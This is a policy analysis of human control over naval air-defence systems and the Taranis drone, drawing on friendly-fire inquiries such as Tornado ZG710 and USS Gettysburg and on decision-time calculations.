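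There appear to be no public reports of a Type 45 shooting anything down in combat in 2025 or 2026. In February 2026 the crew of HMS Duncan practised the whole sequence from detection to engagement off the Welsh coast, against target drones and simulated ballistic missiles. They destroyed five aerial targets in four days, according to Taylor's *Drone swarm defense exercise conducted for Royal Navy destroyer by QinetiQ* (2026). In March the government sent HMS Dragon to the eastern Mediterranean after attacks on British bases in Cyprus. She also passed through the Red Sea before returning home in October, and Naval Today's *UK's Type 45 destroyer returns home after Middle East mission* (2026) mentions no shoot-down. The combat evidence therefore comes from one ship under one captain, and covers eight drones and one missile.

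### Seconds per decision

Accounts of the crew's decision times vary. The Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond shoots down Houthi missile* (2024) quotes Evans as saying that his sailors reacted to the April missile "in a split second". The navy's *HMS Diamond's heroics recognised by the US Navy* (2025) says that each action lasted "a matter of seconds" after many hours on watch. Lieutenant Commander Martyn Harris, the ship's second-in-command, gave the BBC a more useful figure of two minutes to react to the launch of a ballistic missile travelling at more than three times the speed of sound. Tom Sharpe, a former navy commander, calculated that a missile at 2,000 mph would give a ship 30 seconds' notice, Forces News reported.

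Harris and Sharpe are probably timing from different moments. At about 1,000 metres per second, a missile covers 120 km in two minutes, so Harris is timing from launch or soon after. Sharpe's 30 seconds corresponds to 27 km, which is closer to the distance at which a ship that had missed the launch would have to act.

The time available to respond to a low-flying object begins when it comes over the radar's horizon. The distance to that point in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the target, both in metres. With a radar 30 metres above the sea, the ship can first detect a drone flying at 50 metres about 52 km away, and a cruise missile at 5 metres about 32 km away.

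The table converts these distances into time for a decision. It assumes that the Aster must meet the target at least 10 km from the ship and averages 1,000 metres per second, so it needs ten seconds to get there. The officer's time is the warning time minus both those ten seconds and the time the target needs to cover the last 10 km. The drone and cruise missile speeds are illustrative round figures.

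| Target | Speed | Warning | Time to decide if it comes alone | Time for each of seven at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 1,040 s | 830 s (14 min) | 119 s |
| Low cruise missile | 300 m/s | 107 s | 63 s | 9 s |
| Ballistic missile, Harris's warning | 1,000 m/s | 120 s | 100 s | 14 s |
| Ballistic missile, Sharpe's warning | 894 m/s | 30 s | 9 s | 1.3 s |

On these figures, Diamond's officers had about two minutes for each of their seven drones in January, if they recognised each one as soon as it came over the horizon. If they had faced all 18 drones, they would have had 46 seconds per drone, and with 40 drones about 21 seconds. Any of these times is long enough for a trained officer to look at a track and decide whether to fire.

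Late recognition leaves much less time. An officer who is sure what the drones are only when they are 20 km away has 27 seconds to decide on each of seven, or 11 seconds on each of 18. The real raid also mixed drones with missiles, and someone had to assign targets to ships, so nobody could spend the whole interval looking at one track. However, the navy described a first wave and then further attacks, which would have spread the decisions out. The decision to fire the gun at a drone probably came late, since a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers its last 2 km in 40 seconds.

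A single ballistic missile leaves enough time for approval if the crew learns of the launch. The April engagement supports this, because the crew stopped the one missile that came. Professor Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a former scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, told the Lords committee that against hypersonic missiles "there is no way of having a human in the loop". The table supports him for several missiles with short warning, where an officer would have about a second for each. It does not show that modern air defence in general is too fast for human approval, as people sometimes take such remarks to mean.

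### Why more range means more aircraft to tell apart

A longer-range radar gives the crew more warning, but it also shows them more objects that they must not hit. Warning time grows in proportion to range, while the area covered grows with the square of the range. At 250 miles (402 km), the crew has nearly eight times the warning it has at 52 km, and the radar covers an area 60 times as large, more than twice the size of the United Kingdom.

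An airliner cruising at 250 metres per second takes 27 minutes to cross from the edge of that area to the ship. In that time the crew can compare it with the published flight routes, look for its transponder signal (the coded reply that civil aircraft send to radar) and call it by radio. The crew loses this time when the aircraft takes off nearby. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, operating close to an Iranian airport, shot down an airliner four minutes after it appeared on the ship's radar, killing all 290 people on board.

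Dragon's work in 2026 came closer to those conditions than Diamond's. Cyprus has civil airports within a short flight of the British bases, so a ship protecting the bases from drones has civil flights on her radar all day. The Red Sea had fewer airliners but many friendly aircraft. American jets were in the air during the January raid, and Diamond's own Wildcat helicopter played a part. A helicopter flies at about the same speed and height as a propeller drone, and a jet can match a cruise missile in both, as USS Gettysburg's crew found in December 2024.

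Electronic evidence can help crews identify targets. On one escort mission, Diamond's crew detected a radio signal from the ground to several Houthi drones, which suggested hostile control in a way the drones' speed and height could not. Ships can also share what they know. UK Defence Journal reported that in a test firing off Scotland, HMS Defender sent target details to an RAF Typhoon and a track to the frigate HMS Kent. Sharing lets a second crew question a wrong identification, but the mistake spreads if that crew simply accepts it.

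Slow objects are the hardest to identify but leave the most time. A ballistic missile leaves little time, but no crewed aircraft flies like one. The most dangerous case is a low object flying at 200 to 300 metres per second, which could be a cruise missile or a friendly jet. The officer has about a minute to decide.

### What the Sea Viper Evolution upgrade changes

Type 45s can already deal with short-range ballistic missiles. According to UK Defence Journal, Sea Viper Evolution is meant for medium-range ones, which come in faster. In January 2024 MBDA announced three contracts worth about £400 million, two for the upgrade and one for five years of support (ASDNews, *Royal Navy's Sea Viper to Take on Ballistic Threats*, 2024). The first phase brings a new version of the Aster 30 with a warhead for both ballistic and ordinary targets. It also updates the Sampson's software so that the radar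 can search for and track ballistic missiles, and adds ballistic missile rules to the command system.

Better tracking mostly gives operators back the time they lose to faster missiles. A missile arriving at 3,000 metres per second, a plausible speed for one with a range of around 1,000 km, covers 250 miles in 134 seconds. If the radar detects it at that distance, the crew has about as long as Harris had in 2024, but detection at half the distance leaves them 67 seconds.

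The new rules in the command system probably matter more. Specialists ashore would decide, months before an attack, which ballistic missiles the software ranks first and which Aster it assigns to each. An officer with a minute to act will seldom have grounds to overrule the ranking on the screen. The navy could still accurately describe the launch as an officer's decision, but the specialists would already have made much of it.

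The navy went further in this direction in a 2021 trial of two programs, Startle and Sycoiea, which detected threats and recommended the best weapon to operators, with live missiles as targets. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks of the frigate HMS Lancaster said that he could identify missiles faster than usual and "even outwit the operations room", according to the Royal Navy (2021). Faster identification gives an officer more time to think, but it doesn't improve judgement if the crew fires as soon as the advice appears. The navy has not announced that either program is part of Sea Viper.

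A separate plan adds 24 Sea Ceptor missiles to each destroyer, raising the total from 48 to 72, and retires the Aster 15. According to Defense Advancement's *Royal Navy Type 45 Destroyers to Receive Firepower Upgrade*, the first ship was due by summer 2026 and the last by winter 2032. An officer with 48 missiles, each costing over £1 million, has reason to be sure of a target before firing, so a larger stock makes it easier to fire at a contact that may not be a hostile drone. Janes reports that Sea Ceptor can also hit fast attack boats. These boats have crews, so firing rules written for drones and missiles should not apply to them.

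In October 2026, photographs showed unexplained launchers in containers on HMS Dauntless, apparently for drone interceptors (Vavasseur, 2026, *New Drone Interceptors on Royal Navy Type 45 Destroyer*). There is no public information on who would steer or approve the interceptors.

### The five questions for approved firing

An air warfare officer chooses the target, which is a single numbered track. The officer has reports from the radars, electronic sensors, other ships and sometimes a camera. Nearly all of this information comes through machines, and at night or at long range nobody sees the target directly.

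The rules of engagement, the authority the captain has delegated, and the missile's range limit the crew's use of Sea Viper. The first two are secret, but the crew's decisions to hold fire show that they restricted its use in practice.

Before launch, the software's ranking of threats influences the crew's choice of target. After launch, the system determines the missile's route and, in the last seconds, which radar echo it follows.

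No missile leaves without an order, so the crew can prevent a launch by not giving one. A captain who is following the engagement can also intervene. After launch, the Aster takes about ten seconds to reach a target 10 km away and about half a minute to reach one 30 km away. The ship sends the missile corrections during flight, so it could conceivably also order it to break off, but no public source describes such an order.

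The officer who fires and the captain are accountable for the result. The navy named Funnell in a press release about a success, but a published inquiry into a mistake would be a better test of that accountability. Diamond's deployment led to no such inquiry.

Approved firing comfortably meets the UK standard against drones, because the officer has time to doubt the track and ask for a second opinion. It also meets the standard against a single ballistic missile, although the officer does little more than confirm a computer's prediction of where the missile will fall. That limited check matters less because mistaking an airliner for an object travelling at three times the speed of sound is very unlikely. When several low, fast objects approach at once, nine seconds for each is too little time to rule out a friendly jet, and approval can become the "nominal" control that Boardman and McNeish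 warned about.

### The five questions for automatic firing

If the navy uses an automatic mode, the people who wrote the firing rules choose the kind of target, and whoever switches the mode on chooses the time and place. As with Phalanx, that person's knowledge of what is in the air becomes more out of date each time another aircraft takes off.

The useful limits would be a minimum speed, a band of heights, a sector of sky and an end time. It is unknown whether Type 45 crews can set all of these. With the mode on, the software identifies which tracks are threats, selects the missile and times the launch. The Aster then homes as before.

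A supervisor would have the same number of seconds as in the table, but if the officer were still unsure when time ran out, Sea Viper would fire. With a drone 14 minutes away, there is no reason to accept that risk. With seven ballistic missiles and one second for each, a veto is almost meaningless, and human control has to come entirely from the limits set on the system.

The captain would answer for a mistake. Responsibility would also reach the authors of the rules, whom the public could not identify.

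Lord Sedwill distinguished single autonomous weapons, which have a long history, from handing the command system itself to an algorithm, which he called "qualitatively different". Automatic Sea Viper would hand over one ship's command system in this way, since the software would choose among everything within the missiles' reach. The case for allowing this is sound when the profile accepts only objects faster than any crewed aircraft, the ship is actually under attack and an officer is watching. Automatic firing would then meet the standard, and refusing it could lead to the crew's deaths.

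It would fail the standard if the profile also included drones or targets moving at jet speed while friendly aircraft were flying or airliners were near. A sea-skimming cruise missile far from any air route is an intermediate case. The captain would have to know that no friendly jet was flying low in that sector, and the captain of a destroyer off Cyprus could seldom be sure of that.

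## Checking whether a supervisor could have intervened

A navy can truthfully say that an officer is able to stop a weapon even if no officer at the console would have stopped it in time. An assessor can test the claim by imagining a specific mistake, such as the system identifying a friendly jet as a missile, and asking whether the officer would notice before the system fired.

Whether a supervisor could have intervened depends partly on how much time they had after they could see that something was wrong. An officer may have a minute to look at a track but no time to catch the error if the screen shows the same wrong symbol throughout. The supervisor also needs information that the machine has not already used, because a second display fed by the same radar repeats the mistake. A doubtful track gets less attention when it is the fortieth of the night than when it is the only one. Training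 has to include false alarms as well as attacks. Colleagues must also accept that a supervisor may reject the machine's advice, or supervisors won't reject it.

Official inquiries have covered two cases in which American crews shot down friendly aircraft. In both, a person decided to fire.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when an American Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

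The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system's computer recognises hostile missiles by features such as their flight path and the lack of a reply to a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). As the Tornado descended towards its base, its path met the stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's radar screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them, and the aircraft did not answer the IFF challenge. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

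The computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track, so the lack of a reply gave the crew no independent check on that mistaken classification. A call to headquarters might have provided one, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning this isolation rather than a machine firing by itself.

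Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The minute they had was therefore probably long enough to avoid the accident by waiting. But waiting would have seemed the most dangerous choice to a crew who believed a missile was flying at them.

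### What the two inquiries found

The RAF board named eight contributory factors, five of them about the Patriot battery: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

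The other three factors concerned the aircraft and the planning of its flight. ZG710's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The published return procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft used. The board counted this against the battery, although the codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

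US Central Command gave a simpler explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody was charged or disciplined. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told the House of Commons that no single cause was to blame. Both the British and American investigations found that the crew had followed its rules, but only the British investigation criticised those rules.

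The Register (2004) described the American troops as inexperienced, whereas the official summary calls them fully trained. The summary adds that their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. A fully trained crew could therefore still lack the skill it needed that night. A Patriot also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, in the same war.

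According to the British account, people approved the launch, but their control was weak on several of the six dimensions that the Dstl researchers took from NATO work. The crew could have refused the launch, but they had little information about the situation and no reason to doubt the computer.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The American cruiser USS Gettysburg had more people, better equipment and other ships to consult. Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), it fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which drew on the navy's 152-page investigation, Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

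The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Janes described several hours of defence against them before the shootdown. Several sources of information then failed or weakened together:

- Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m.
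- The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
- Gettysburg had reduced her radar coverage so that her own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before she fired.
- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

Most of these details come from The War Zone. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had changed and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown". The captain took them for anti-ship missiles.

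Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and did not accept the failed equipment as an excuse, because he had other information that weighed against the decision. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not press their doubts. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the failure to a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for subordinates insisting on being heard, and too little joint training. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

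People outside the ship also failed to intervene in time. At 11:25 p.m. a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so the order came several minutes too late to prevent the second launch. Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, but he would have had to understand the mistake and contact the ship within about a minute. A superior on another ship is therefore a weak safeguard in a fast engagement, however much authority he has.

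### Would less automation have helped?

Removing automatic firing would not have saved either aircraft, since people ordered both launches. Removing the automated identification would probably have made things worse, because at night a crew without IFF or a shared air picture has little except speed, height and direction to tell a returning jet from a missile. Those same measurements led to the Patriot computer's misidentification.

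A better argument for removing the equipment is that a crew may trust it too much. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. A crew without the equipment would not have relied on it, and might have called the carrier before firing.

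As an invented example, suppose 100 fast objects are approaching a carrier, of which 90 are its own jets and 10 are missiles. If IFF fails to get an answer from 1 per cent of the jets, about one jet stays silent along with the 10 missiles, and a silent object has about a 92 per cent chance of being a missile. If IFF fails on half the jets, 45 stay silent, and the chance falls to 18 per cent. A silent object looks the same on the screen in both cases, so an officer who doesn't know how often IFF fails cannot tell how likely the object is to be a missile.

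It was therefore more important for the crew to know that the equipment had failed than to be rid of it. The US Navy drew a similar conclusion. It found that the IFF software problem extended beyond cruisers, spent over $55 million correcting faults in its ships' Aegis combat systems, and began 15 training initiatives.

An automatic mode might have done better than the captain if its rules had excluded anything flying at landing speed. With looser rules and the same false identification, it would have fired at the same jets, and perhaps at the third one too. The report is too heavily redacted for an outsider to tell which would have happened.

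### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Two shootdowns are too few to show whether operators in general have lost control. *Meaning-less human control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) looks for a pattern across 28 air defence systems from around the world, cataloguing their automated and autonomous functions and examining well-known failures, including the shooting down of an Iran Air airliner. Bode (2021) summarised the result as a gradual loss of meaningful human control in specific situations over decades of developing, testing and using such systems.

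Watts told the House of Lords committee that they think this happened because operators went from active controllers to passive supervisors as machines took over more of the work. Operators sometimes appeared to lose track of the situation and of how the system chose its targets. Watts attributed this to the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands of supervision.

The Tornado and Gettysburg cases fit this explanation if it is applied to each step of the attack separately. Both crews were active at the "decide" step, where they gave an order to fire, but passive at the "identify" step, where they accepted a label that was wrong or missing. An official could accurately say that either crew controlled the weapon and still overlook the mistake.

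The study is weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Its catalogue comes from open sources, which rarely establish what an operator does today, let alone what one did 30 years ago, and a claim about change over time requires both. Failures are also overrepresented in these sources because they attract inquiries and headlines, while an operator who rejects a false track leaves no public record. The study gives good reason to check the supervisor's role in any air defence system, but it does not establish whether a supervisor of Phalanx or Sea Viper could intervene.

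### Measuring trust in both directions

A trial can test supervision more directly, provided the machine is sometimes wrong and the crew does not know when. Evaluators have to count separately how often the crew accepts bad advice and how often it refuses good advice.

Suppose a trial produces 100 alerts, 90 for missiles and 10 for friendly jets. One crew fires every time and makes 90 correct decisions. Another crew holds fire on eight of the ten jets, but also on nine of the 90 missiles, and makes 89 correct decisions. The two crews have nearly the same overall accuracy, although the first is not supervising anything. A finding that operators made the right decision in 90 per cent of engagements is therefore almost no evidence of whether they could catch the machine's mistakes.

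The trial also needs enough false alerts. A crew that misses one false alert in four would still catch all of ten about 6 per cent of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of one in twenty with similar confidence takes about 60 false alerts without an error. If half of all alerts are false, the crew will learn to be suspicious and do better than it would at sea, but at one false alert a week on one console, the trial would last more than a year. Simulators ashore, with many crews and long, mostly uneventful watches, offer a reasonable compromise. Operators should also face alerts late in a watch, since Gettysburg's crew had already been in combat for hours.

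### When a refusal costs lives

Holding fire can be as deadly as firing on friendly forces. The crew of USS Stark had its Phalanx in standby when two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. In January 2024 a drone killed American troops at the Tower 22 base. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). An automatic system that held fire on friendly aircraft would also have let the drone through if it had made the same mistake.

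Not every successful attack is evidence for faster firing. Euronews' *Iranian drone that killed US soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defences* (2026) reports on an army inquiry into the deaths of six American soldiers. If the defences never detected the drone, an automatic mode would have had no target. The case for automatic firing is strongest when a crew detects a missile but has no time to approve the shot, as when several fast missiles approach a ship at once.

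This example compares the deaths that would result from the two trial crews' decisions. It assumes that every shot hits, that each missile let through kills 37 people, as the attack on the Stark did, that each jet shot down kills two, and that an airliner carries 290 people, as Iran Air's did. Throughout, the checking crew holds fire on eight friendly aircraft in ten and one missile in ten.

| 100 alerts | Deaths if the crew always fires | Deaths if the crew checks |
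|---|---|---|
| 90 missiles, 10 friendly jets | 20 | 337 |
| 10 missiles, 90 friendly jets | 180 | 73 |
| 90 missiles, 10 airliners | 2,900 | 913 |

In a heavy missile attack with only military jets nearby, the crew that always fires saves far more lives than the checking crew. The checking crew would save as many only if other defences stopped about 19 of every 20 missiles it let through. This is a serious argument for automatic defence and for training crews to engage early. But the checking crew saves more lives when most alerts are false or when the aircraft at risk are airliners, and a destroyer off Cyprus is likely to meet those conditions on most days.

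The example leaves out an important possibility, that a crew with working IFF and an open line to the carrier could check in five seconds without letting any missiles through. Real raids also mix the categories. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack by aircraft, missiles and drones, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). All six crew members survived.

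### Signs that supervision is nominal

Some signs appear in manuals, training schedules and logs, and an assessor can look for them before anything goes wrong.

- The console shows a conclusion, such as a missile symbol, without the measurements behind it or a warning that one of them is missing.
- Operators cannot see whether IFF and the data links are working, or do not hear about faults when they take over a watch.
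- The only people whom the operator can consult are looking at the same data.
- The interval between the first visible sign of a mistake and the shot is shorter than the time that ordinary crews took in trials.
- Exercises contain attacks but no false alarms.
- Orders set out when to fire, but give no procedure for a doubtful track and do not protect an operator who holds fire in good faith.
- The logs show no refusals at all, even when testers have fed the system false targets.

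A crew may accept all of a computer's advice because the advice is good, so never rejecting it proves little about whether they could have intervened, unless somebody has tested them with wrong advice. A refusal to fire is better evidence, as when HMS Diamond's crew let ballistic missiles pass, but an assessor still has to check whether the crew overruled the computer or followed it.

A single sign can be enough to show that a supervisor could not have intervened if it concerns time or information, because even a skilled operator cannot correct an error that becomes visible only after the shot. Poor training and a culture of deference are easier to fix, and a navy that finds them can still run the same system safely once it has changed its drills. Until then, it should not count the operator as a safeguard.

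## Taranis: what the trials showed and what they left untested

BAE Systems designed the Taranis drone to search for targets by itself and wait for a person's approval before attacking. From a ground station far from the target, that person could question the machine without risking their own life, which the Patriot crew of 2003 believed they could not do. Taranis never left the test range, so the trials can show how the designers divided the work between person and machine, but not how a commander would have used the freedom to question it in a war.

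### The programme and its cost

Burt (2018), in *Off the Leash*, a study for Drone Wars UK, dates the start of the programme to 2006. In AFCEA's *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring*, an interview from about 2007, BAE's project director Christopher Allam said the ministry wanted an aircraft that could operate for long periods far behind enemy lines. Rolls-Royce adapted the engine of the Hawk jet trainer, GE Aviation worked on the aircraft's systems, and QinetiQ, a British defence research company, developed the autonomy with BAE. Allam expected flights in 2009. When the ministry unveiled the aircraft in July 2010, it promised flights in 2011, but the first took place in August 2013.

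The two published costs for Taranis, £143 million and £185 million, refer to different dates. The first is the planned total after the ministry added £18 million in 2010, given as £142.5 million in AIN's *UK Unveils Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* (2010). The second is what the project had cost by February 2014. FlightGlobal compares it with an original projection of £140 million, but subtracting the £18 million suggests that the first budget was nearer £124 million. Nigel Whitehead of BAE attributed the rise to "opportunities to expand the nature of what we were testing" but did not list them. AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* reported that the bill had passed £200 million by mid-2016 and that another £40 million was likely. Government and industry each paid half, according to a ministry reply to a freedom of information request that Burt cites.

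The first phase of trials, in 2013, included flights of up to an hour. For the second, over the following winter, the team replaced the probe on the aircraft's nose with sensors set flush in its skin, so that it flew in its stealthy form. The third took place in 2015 and finished in August according to AIN's 2016 article, or in November according to Pocock (2015), *Third Series of Test Flights Completed by All-British UCAV*. In mid-2016 BAE and the ministry were still discussing a fourth phase. A BAE manager told Defense News' *UK Considers Further Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Tests* that the aircraft could do more, but that the partners first had to ask, "What will it achieve?" Nobody appears to have reported a later flight or a formal end to the programme.

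The ministry had meant the results to inform a £120 million study with France of a joint combat drone. Each country guarded its secrets, and Whitehead said in 2015 that the two sides were not yet ready to give away "any crown jewels". In 2016 the governments pledged £1.5 billion for a prototype, which they do not appear to have built. The RAF's next attempt, Mosquito, ended at the design stage because smaller and cheaper aircraft looked like better value, Janes reported. The work mainly left experience, and BAE cited Taranis as part of its record when it proposed new uncrewed aircraft in Breaking Defense. *Autonomous combat aircraft unveiled for Royal Air Force missions* (Taylor, 2026) reports that BAE intends a Typhoon pilot or a mission commander to control its current demonstrator, Brontanax.

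### Flying, finding targets and firing

The word "autonomous" covered three different abilities in Taranis, and the trials tested them to very different degrees.

| Ability | What the designers intended | What the team tried | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying and navigating | Taxi, take off, plan a route, avoid threats and land with nobody steering | Nearly all of it in flight; the response to threats was on trial, but its results are unpublished | BAE's engineers and chief test pilot; the ministry for the first flights |
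| Finding and proposing targets | Search an area, match objects to stored criteria, send an image to the ground | Detecting and locating targets in flight; no error rates published | BAE's engineers |
| Releasing weapons | Attack after a person approves | Simulated attacks | BAE's engineers and trade press |

The flying is the best-documented part of the trials. In automatic mode the aircraft followed a list of waypoints, each with instructions about speed, height or turning. The second flight had 47. This resembles an airliner's autopilot, and people had made nearly all the choices on the ground. In autonomous mode, which the aircraft could enter and leave only at specified points, it worked out its own path inside a box of airspace. Testers inserted "pop-up" threats, such as an anti-aircraft missile site, to see whether it would steer around them. Manual mode was a backup for bringing the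 aircraft home. The team never needed it and switched it on for only 90 seconds, to compare the aircraft's behaviour with the simulator.

There is less evidence about how well Taranis could find targets. Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, described a sensor searching the box for objects such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. Aircraft shelters are large, fixed and seldom used by civilians, but a vehicle on a road may belong to anyone. BAE has not said which of these the aircraft looked for in flight, how often it proposed the wrong object, or whether the testers put out decoys. Whitehead told a London audience that Taranis had met all its test objectives, but those objectives are also secret, and his company hoped for further contracts.

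On the available evidence, Taranis never released a weapon and probably never carried one. AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* reported in 2014 that the British programme was understood to have no weapons drop planned, although the French-led Neuron demonstrator was due to make one. FlightGlobal's account of the first flights mentions no weapon, and Defence Blog described Taranis as unarmed shortly before the third phase. The BAE team could not discuss that phase in public, so a secret test with a weapon on board remains possible.

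### The planned mission, step by step

A leaflet BAE Systems issued before the flights describes much the same mission as the engineers' later talks. In the second phase, the team flew the whole sequence with a simulated attack.

1. People plan the route, draw the box in which the aircraft may search and set the criteria for a target. This is the first human decision.
2. The aircraft taxis, takes off and flies to the area along a corridor in the sky.
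3. It searches the box on a path of its own.
4. When an object matches the criteria, it works out the object's position and transmits an image.
5. The mission commander accepts or rejects the target. This is the second human decision.
6. If the commander accepts, the aircraft plans its attack run.
7. It strikes and then checks the damage.
8. It attacks again only if the mission requires it and a person authorises it, which is a third human decision.
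9. It leaves the area, flies home and lands.

The sources differ over step 6. In the leaflet, the commander verifies the target and then authorises the simulated release, while AIN's 2016 account mentions only one approval, after which the aircraft sets up the attack. The difference affects what the commander knows when the weapon falls. If, for example, the commander approved the attack when the aircraft was 30 km from the target and flying at 200 metres per second, it would arrive 150 seconds later. In that time, a bus travelling at 50 km/h could cover about 2 km and reach the target. A second approval just before release would give the commander a chance to notice the bus. With a single approval, the commander would have to keep watching and be able to call off the attack.

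The first human decision also shapes the second. The aircraft would show people only the sensor findings it classed as relevant, according to Wathall, in *The RAF Drones That Could Kill Without Human Approval*. A commander could therefore reject a farm lorry that the software had mistaken for a military one, but an image framed around an aircraft shelter might not show families camping behind it. Breeze warned about this problem, although Taranis at least offered a picture instead of a symbol on a radar screen. No account of the flights describes a trial in which the commander was shown false targets.

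### Approval and the claim of "full autonomy"

Officials described Taranis as fully autonomous before the newspapers did. Burt records that the UK Ministry of Defence called it "fully autonomous", and that Lord Drayson, a former defence procurement minister, said it would have "almost no need for operator input". In 2014 the ministry credited BAE with the "full autonomy elements" in an announcement that also described a human operator in control. The two descriptions are compatible if "full autonomy" refers to flying and searching.

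Statements about attacks are more consistent. In about 2007, Allam described approval before attack as part of the design, and the 2010 unveiling came with a promise of control by military crews. In 2014, Chris Garside, a BAE engineering director, said that the system "seeks approval". Air Vice-Marshal Sue Gray said the plan was not for a future aircraft "to fly and fight on its own", but she was explaining that it would accompany crewed jets, so her remark is weaker evidence about who would approve its shots.

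The press claim that Taranis could kill without human approval is based on what might be allowed in future. Wathall makes the claim in her headline, but her article describes a series of points at which a person has to agree, and adds that a change in the law would allow designers to remove them. Burt writes that in 2016 Clive Marrison, BAE's programme manager, thought it "highly likely" that British rules would keep a person in charge of targets but warned that "the Rules of Engagement could change". Burt also cites press reports that the project allowed for a future need to strike without approval, and concludes that Taranis appears able to attack autonomously.

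The flights don't fully support that conclusion, since every attack that BAE has described included a request for approval, but it is still a reasonable worry about the design. Taranis could already find an object, plan an attack and judge the damage, so the commander's approval was the main step left to remove. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes British doctrine from 2011 that described firing without approval as "only a small technical step" from searching and then reporting to a supervisor.

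Software needs to be much more reliable to fire by itself than to propose targets. Software that proposes the wrong object one time in five can still help a commander who checks every proposal, but it would be unacceptable if it fired by itself. The trials might have shown that Taranis was good enough to propose targets without showing whether it was good enough to fire by itself.

Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that existing rules do not explicitly demand meaningful human control of each attack, so the law is a weaker barrier than Wathall suggests when she writes that it requires human intervention. The approval step therefore rested mainly on policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told Parliament that no planned offensive system would "have the capability to prosecute targets without involving a human". That promise did not cover Taranis, because it was a demonstrator. An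 operational version with a switch for turning approval off would have broken the promise, even if nobody ever used the switch.

### When the data link fails

Approval depends on a working link between the aircraft and the ground, which the enemy can jam. Allam said that the aircraft might also transmit only when necessary, to save bandwidth or stay hidden. In a display BAE prepared in 2016, a drone went silent, found anti-aircraft missile sites and then renewed contact so that the commander could review the target.

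The effect depends on when contact is lost. If the link fails before the commander answers, or before a refusal reaches the aircraft, the aircraft has no approval and, on BAE's description, may not attack. If the link fails after the aircraft has received approval, the commander may see an ambulance beside the target and be unable to withdraw that approval.

Engineers could deal with this by making an approval expire after a set number of seconds, or by requiring a fresh one at the moment of release. The public accounts do not mention either feature, or whether an aircraft that had lost contact would go home, keep searching or circle until the link returned. Britain's Watchkeeper surveillance drone can glide to a preset landing site if it loses contact, according to its manufacturer, but it is unarmed, so its procedure does not cover an interrupted attack.

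The trials tested the communications link under easy conditions. The aircraft used direct radio contact with the ground station, which its own manoeuvres could block, and Woomera had few competing signals. By the formula used for Sea Viper's radar, an aircraft at 10,000 metres is above the horizon of a 10-metre antenna out to about 425 km. In 2010 the UK Ministry of Defence spoke of striking targets "even in another continent". That would require satellites or other aircraft to relay the signal, giving an enemy more links to attack.

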